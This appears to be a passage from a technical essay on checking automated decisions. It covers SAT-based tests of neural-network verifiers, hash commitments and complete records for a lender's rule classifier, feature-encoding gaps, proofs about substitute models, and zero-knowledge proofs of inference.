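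The organisers usually don't know the right answer either. When tools disagree, they accept the answer "violated" only if it comes with a valid counterexample. A false "holds" therefore loses 150 points if another tool finds a counterexample, but otherwise earns 10 points, like a correct answer. The penalty discourages guessing, but a guess of "holds" still gains points on average if the chance of getting caught is below 1 in 16.

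Problems with known answers allow a stricter test. The 2025 competition included a benchmark of such problems, sat-relu, with networks built from SAT formulas. One can build such a network with ReLU, the function max(0, *z*) used in many neural networks. Each clause becomes a term that is 0 if the clause holds and 1 if it fails. For *x* ∨ ¬*y*, the term is max(0, *y* − *x*). The network's output is the sum of these terms, which for inputs of 0 and 1 is the number of clauses that fail.

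Inputs between 0 and 1 need an extra term. No assignment satisfies the four clauses *x* ∨ *y*, *x* ∨ ¬*y*, ¬*x* ∨ *y* and ¬*x* ∨ ¬*y*, but at *x* = *y* = ½ all four terms are 0, as if every clause held. Adding each input's distance to the nearest whole number, which is *x* − max(0, 2*x* − 1) for *x*, corrects this by raising the output at that point to 1.

With these extra terms, the output reaches 0 if the formula is satisfiable and is at least 1 everywhere if it isn't. If the formula is unsatisfiable, rounding every input to 0 or 1 makes some clause fail, so that clause's term is 1. Rounding changes the term by no more than the distances the clause's inputs move, and the output already includes those distances, so it was at least 1 before rounding too.

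The verifier must decide whether the output always stays above ½. If the formula is satisfiable, "holds" is the wrong answer, even if no other tool finds a counterexample. A SAT solver's checked proof that the formula is unsatisfiable confirms that "holds" is right. The gap between 0 and 1 is too wide for ordinary rounding errors to matter in a small network.

Such a test can show that a verifier is unsound, but passing it doesn't prove that the verifier's answer about a different network, such as one trained on loan data, is correct. Tools that write proofs are easier to test because, as Bjørner and colleagues explain, the tester doesn't need to know the right answer in advance. The checker can also find a faulty step in a run that happens to reach the correct answer.

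## Whether the certified formula is the system that decided

The lender's original rules and the corrected ones, in which *r*<sub>2</sub> also requires "not *b*", disagree on only two of the sixteen possible applicants. Suppose the lender makes its receipts from the corrected rules while its server still runs the old ones. For the other fourteen applicants, the server's decision matches the receipt, so nothing looks wrong. A verified checker can't detect that the server runs different rules, because it has no access to the server.

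A company could deliberately certify one system and use another to make decisions. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) mention in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that providers may quietly serve a smaller or more coarsely rounded model than the one they advertise.

### Fixing the model in advance

A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. If a receipt contains the hash of the rule file, anyone with the file can check that it is the one the receipt refers to. But a lender that calculates the hash after the decision can still write rules to fit the decision and then hash those.

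Publishing the hash before the first application arrives prevents this. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose doing so in *Constrained Policy Optimization for Provably Fair Order Matching*, for a program that matches buyers and sellers on an exchange. The operator records the model's hash on a public blockchain and puts the model in a public store. Anyone can then rerun the model on the recorded input and challenge the original result if theirs differs. They also describe a weaker test, which only checks that the result meets published fairness limits and that the money adds up. They note that this test can't show that the declared model produced the result.

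Rerunning the declared model can't show that it made the original decision either, because the server may have run something else that gave the same output. But if the outputs agree for every applicant, each one got the decision that the declared model would have given, and it hardly matters which system ran. The more important question is whether someone can check every decision.

The hash also has to come before any audit that uses test cases. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues show in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) how a company that knows the audit data can choose its training data so that the model passes. The company then deploys that same model, so the hash matches. One of their models scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on new data of the same kind. Six of the nine published audit schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable. A solver's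 proof about every possible input avoids this problem because it uses no test cases.

### Decisions missing from the record

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveEvidence*, separate the identity of the model from the completeness of the record. Their AI agent answers questions using images, each of which takes time and computation to view. Before every step, the agent's controller writes a certificate containing the chosen action and hashes of the situation, the possible actions, their scores and costs, and the controller's parameters. Each certificate also includes the hash of the previous one, which links the steps into a chain. An independently written verifier recalculates the decision and makes three checks.

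| Check | What it depends on | Equivalent for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| The decision agrees with the declared model | the controller's hashes and a recalculation | the published rules give this applicant this decision |
| The record is complete from a trusted starting point | a commitment to the record, stored outside the controller | every application has an entry |
| The record agrees with an outside monitor | receipts from a separate program that handles every image request | the bank's payments match the approvals |

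Hashes made by the controller are enough for only the first check. The other two require parts that the controller can't alter, which Hu and colleagues assume can be trusted. In a test with 2,000 altered records, their system detected 96.7% of the alterations.

A lender that reports only favourable cases can pass the first check every time. Suppose it decides 1,000 applications, 30 of them from people with a default, collateral and no high debt. It has published the hash of the corrected rules, but its server runs the old ones and approves all 30, breaking its promise about defaults each time. The lender issues receipts only for the other 970. Each receipt has the right hash and a valid proof, and a rerun gives the same decision.

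*Notarized Agents* (2026) describes the same weakness in public logs of receipts. A log can prove that it contains a particular receipt, but if it returns ten receipts when twenty exist, all ten pass every check. The owner of the receipts can find the other ten by downloading the whole log and searching it. That doesn't help with the 30 missing approvals, because the lender never entered them. A hash chain doesn't help either, since it reveals when an entry has been removed but not when one was never written.

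The remedy is to compare the record with one that somebody else keeps. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a firm that claims a person approves every email its AI agent sends to outsiders. All such emails pass through a mail gateway, which keeps its own list, so an auditor can look for emails on that list that lack a recorded approval. One authenticated violation refutes the claim, even if other records are missing, but confirming the claim requires evidence that the records cover every email. With neither, the claim remains undecided, which would also be the right verdict on the lender's 970 receipts.

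For loans, the bank's payment records can replace the gateway, and they would expose the 30 payments without receipts. Refusals are harder to check because they produce no payment. Applicants could instead receive a signed acknowledgement when they apply. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) notes that a client who keeps a signed receipt can challenge the operator to produce the matching record. If the acknowledgements were also numbered consecutively, a regulator who collected a few could estimate the total number of applications.

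The design in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* doesn't protect against an administrator who replaces the code, keys, logs and verifier settings together, or against decisions that bypass the recording step. For example, a loan officer who approves a friend's loan by telephone leaves nothing in the log, although the payment would still appear in the bank's records.

### From raw data to features

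The certificate starts from true/false features, so it doesn't check how they were extracted from the original application form or photograph. If a script swaps the columns for defaults and collateral, the lender gets a valid proof based on the wrong features. The receipt should therefore include a hash of the original application and identify the code that turned it into features.

This preparation also affects what a neighbourhood claim means. In their MNIST tests on Tsetlin machines, Przybysz and colleagues turned grey pixels into bits by adaptive thresholding, which compares each pixel with the brightness around it instead of with a fixed value. A simple version sets a pixel's bit to 1 if the pixel is at least as bright as the average of the 3 × 3 square centred on it. In an area where every pixel has brightness 100, all the bits are 1. Now let one pixel in the middle rise to 101. The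 average for each of its eight neighbours rises to 100.11, which is more than their own brightness of 100, so their bits become 0:

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| 1 1 1 | 0 0 0 |
| 1 1 1 | 0 1 0 |
| 1 1 1 | 0 0 0 |

Changing one pixel by one grey level has flipped eight bits, so a certificate for one flip, or even five, doesn't cover it. Practical versions often subtract a constant from the average, which makes flat areas less sensitive, but several bits can still flip wherever neighbouring pixels are close to their thresholds. The possible effect grows with the size of the square. With an 11 × 11 square, one pixel helps set the thresholds of up to 121 pixels.

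With a fixed threshold, changing one pixel flips at most one bit, so a five-flip certificate covers changes of any size to up to five pixels. But it doesn't cover a slight brightening of the whole image, which flips the bit for every pixel just below the threshold.

Data in tables raises the same problem, because one number or category often becomes many bits. *Neural Network-Based Rule Models with Truth Tables* (Benamira, Guérand and colleagues, 2023) turns eight features of a housing dataset into 144 bits, and 24 features of a credit dataset into 330. If age is represented by "over 30", "over 40" and "over 50", going from 29 to 51 flips three bits. If each country of birth has its own bit, changing from one listed country to another flips two bits, so a one-flip certificate doesn't cover that change. The only changes it covers for this feature produce a person born in two listed countries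 or in none.

The encoder can avoid these gaps by including the preparation in the formula. Each grey value takes eight bits, and the condition for the 3 × 3 square requires nine times the pixel's brightness to be at least the sum of the nine values. This inequality compares weighted sums of bits, so it can be written as a pseudo-Boolean constraint, which VeriPB supports. The claim can then refer to grey levels instead of flipped bits. An image of 784 pixels has at most 1,568 neighbours if only one pixel may change by one level, which is few enough to try them all, but up to 3<sup>784</sup> if every pixel may.

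### Proofs about a substitute

Sometimes a neural network makes the decision, but the proof is about rules extracted from it. Whether the proof applies to the network depends on how exact the extraction was.

Benamira and colleagues designed a network that can be translated exactly into logic. They build it from small blocks, each with at most nine binary inputs and one binary output. The calculations inside a block use real-valued weights, which are awkward to translate directly. But nine bits have only 512 combinations, so one can run the block on all of them and write down its truth table. Rules made from this table give the same output as the block for every input. The table already includes the effects of rounding errors, so they don't cause a mismatch as long as the deployed network rounds in the same way.

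In one of their examples, a block takes four features as input and fires only for a person who was born in the UK, wasn't born in the US, isn't married and didn't go to university. Nobody is born in both countries, so they drop the condition about the US. Unlike the network's block, the shortened rule can also fire when both birth features are true. The rules and the network therefore differ only on inputs that no real person has, so a proof about the shortened rules still holds for the network's decisions about real people.

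Their next step is only approximate. When two blocks give the same output at least 90% of the time, they delete one and use the other's output in its place, and they do something similar for blocks that nearly always disagree. The table shows the effect of both steps on three datasets. Complexity is the total size of all the rules.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Complexity before | Complexity after |
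|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (incomes) | 84.6% | 84.2% | 909 | 673 |
| Compas (criminal justice) | 66.4% | 66.4% | 343 | 155 |
| Diabetes (hospital records) | 57.4% | 56.5% | 22,000 | 15,000 |

Accuracy on Adult fell, so at least 0.4% of the test decisions changed. The true share may be much higher, because new errors and corrected ones cancel out in the accuracy figure. For the same reason, the unchanged accuracy on Compas doesn't show that the two models agree. A proof about the reduced rules therefore proves nothing about the original network. The simplest solution is to deploy the reduced rules, so that the proof applies to the system that makes the decisions. On Adult, this lowers accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

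The problem is harder for transformers, the networks behind most language models, because they multiply variable quantities together, which makes them very difficult for solvers. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) includes a method that trains a small substitute network to imitate one part of the model, then uses a solver to compare the substitute with a short program meant to explain it. If the substitute matches the original part on every input in a limited set, the solver's result also applies to the original part on that set. Otherwise, the result applies only to the substitute.

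The method exposed a wrong explanation, a program meant to describe how a model chooses between single and double closing quotation marks. The program agreed with all the examples used to select it, but the solver found a three-symbol input, a double quotation mark between two exclamation marks, for which the program chose a double mark while the model and the substitute both chose a single one.

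Somani altered a larger model, about the size of GPT-2, by removing its normalization steps, replacing selected attention heads (the parts that relate words to one another) with short programs, and retraining only parameters in those programs. The part that closes quotation marks could then be checked on 1,280 listed prompts in 67 seconds. Somani states that the result holds for the altered model and those prompts, not for the original model.

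Even then, the proof concerns a version of the model that calculates with exact fractions, while the running model rounds. The largest difference Somani measured in the relevant scores was about one part in a hundred million. That is reassuring, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. A rule classifier that counts whole votes doesn't have this rounding problem.

### Checking a secret model

A rerun requires the model and the input. The lender may regard its rules as a trade secret, and applicants won't want their finances published. The SAT receipt has the same drawback, because its first nine clauses contain the rules.

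A plain hash doesn't keep such data secret. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* warns that hashes don't hide fields with few possible values, and the loan model has only sixteen possible inputs. An outsider can hash all sixteen and see which one matches. The rules are almost as easy to guess. A rule over four features can require each feature to be true, require it to be false, or ignore it, which gives 81 possible rules and 6,561 ordered pairs of rules.

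A commitment solves this by mixing a secret random number into the calculation. Luck and colleagues define it as both hiding, meaning it reveals nothing about its contents, and binding, meaning its owner can't later claim it contained something else.

Xia and colleagues explain that a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until one remains, lets the owner of a commitment reveal one part and keep the rest secret. The lender could commit to its nine clauses this way, with a separate random number for each. It could then prove the approval by revealing only clauses 3 and 8, the two model clauses in the one-line proof, and rule *r*<sub>2</sub> would stay secret. Proving a refusal would reveal at least one condition from every rule. Recipients also couldn't check whether the hidden clauses contradict the visible ones, so an auditor would have to inspect the whole formula once.

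A zero-knowledge proof can keep all the rules secret. The lender first publishes a commitment to them. For each decision, it then writes the model's calculation as equations, usually with whole numbers modulo a large prime. Let *s<sub>j</sub>* be 1 if a rule includes the literal *l<sub>j</sub>* and 0 if it doesn't. The rule's output is the product of the terms 1 − *s<sub>j</sub>*(1 − *l<sub>j</sub>*), which is 1 exactly when every included literal is true. Further equations require the secret values *s<sub>j</sub>* to match the commitment and the final output to match the announced decision. To convince a verifier that it knows a solution without showing it, the lender commits to the solution and answers random challenges about it. If any equation fails, the answers will almost certainly fail the verifier's checks. The answers reveal only that the equations hold, when they all do.

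Such a proof is quick to check but slow to create. *zkComposer* (2026) reports a test of zkGPT, a system that proves the outputs of a language model. On a machine with 192 processor cores, creating a proof for 64 tokens (words or parts of words) took 147.7 seconds, about 1,600 times as long as the 0.095 seconds the model took to respond. For a larger model, with seven billion parameters, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that another system, zkLLM, took 388.3 seconds to create a proof, which took 2.36 seconds to check.

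*Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it studied offered such proofs, and it rates the technique as still needing research and development. Xia and colleagues list one much faster result, 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model, but it comes from a vendor's blog post and nobody has peer-reviewed it.

A rule classifier should take much less computation to prove. A Tsetlin machine with 2,000 rules over 784 pixels needs about three million of the terms above, while GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, needs roughly eight billion multiplications for 64 tokens. None of the systems Xia and colleagues list was tested on a rule classifier, so the actual amount of computation is unknown.

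The proof also covers only what the equations contain. If they start from the prepared features, the proof can't detect a mistake in the preparation. Nor does it reveal decisions for which the lender creates no proof. Secrecy makes some checks harder, because outsiders can no longer look for odd rules. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) addresses part of this by auditing the answers that clients received, so that a provider can't show the auditor one model and use another for its clients.

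Cheng and colleagues suggest a way to keep the model secret that needs less computation. The operator stores the model encrypted, and each member of a committee holds part of the key. If someone challenges a decision, the committee decrypts the model, reruns it and signs the result. The public has to trust the committee, but for a supervised lender the regulator could take that role. Since a rule classifier runs in a fraction of a second, the regulator could rerun every recorded decision instead of waiting for challenges.
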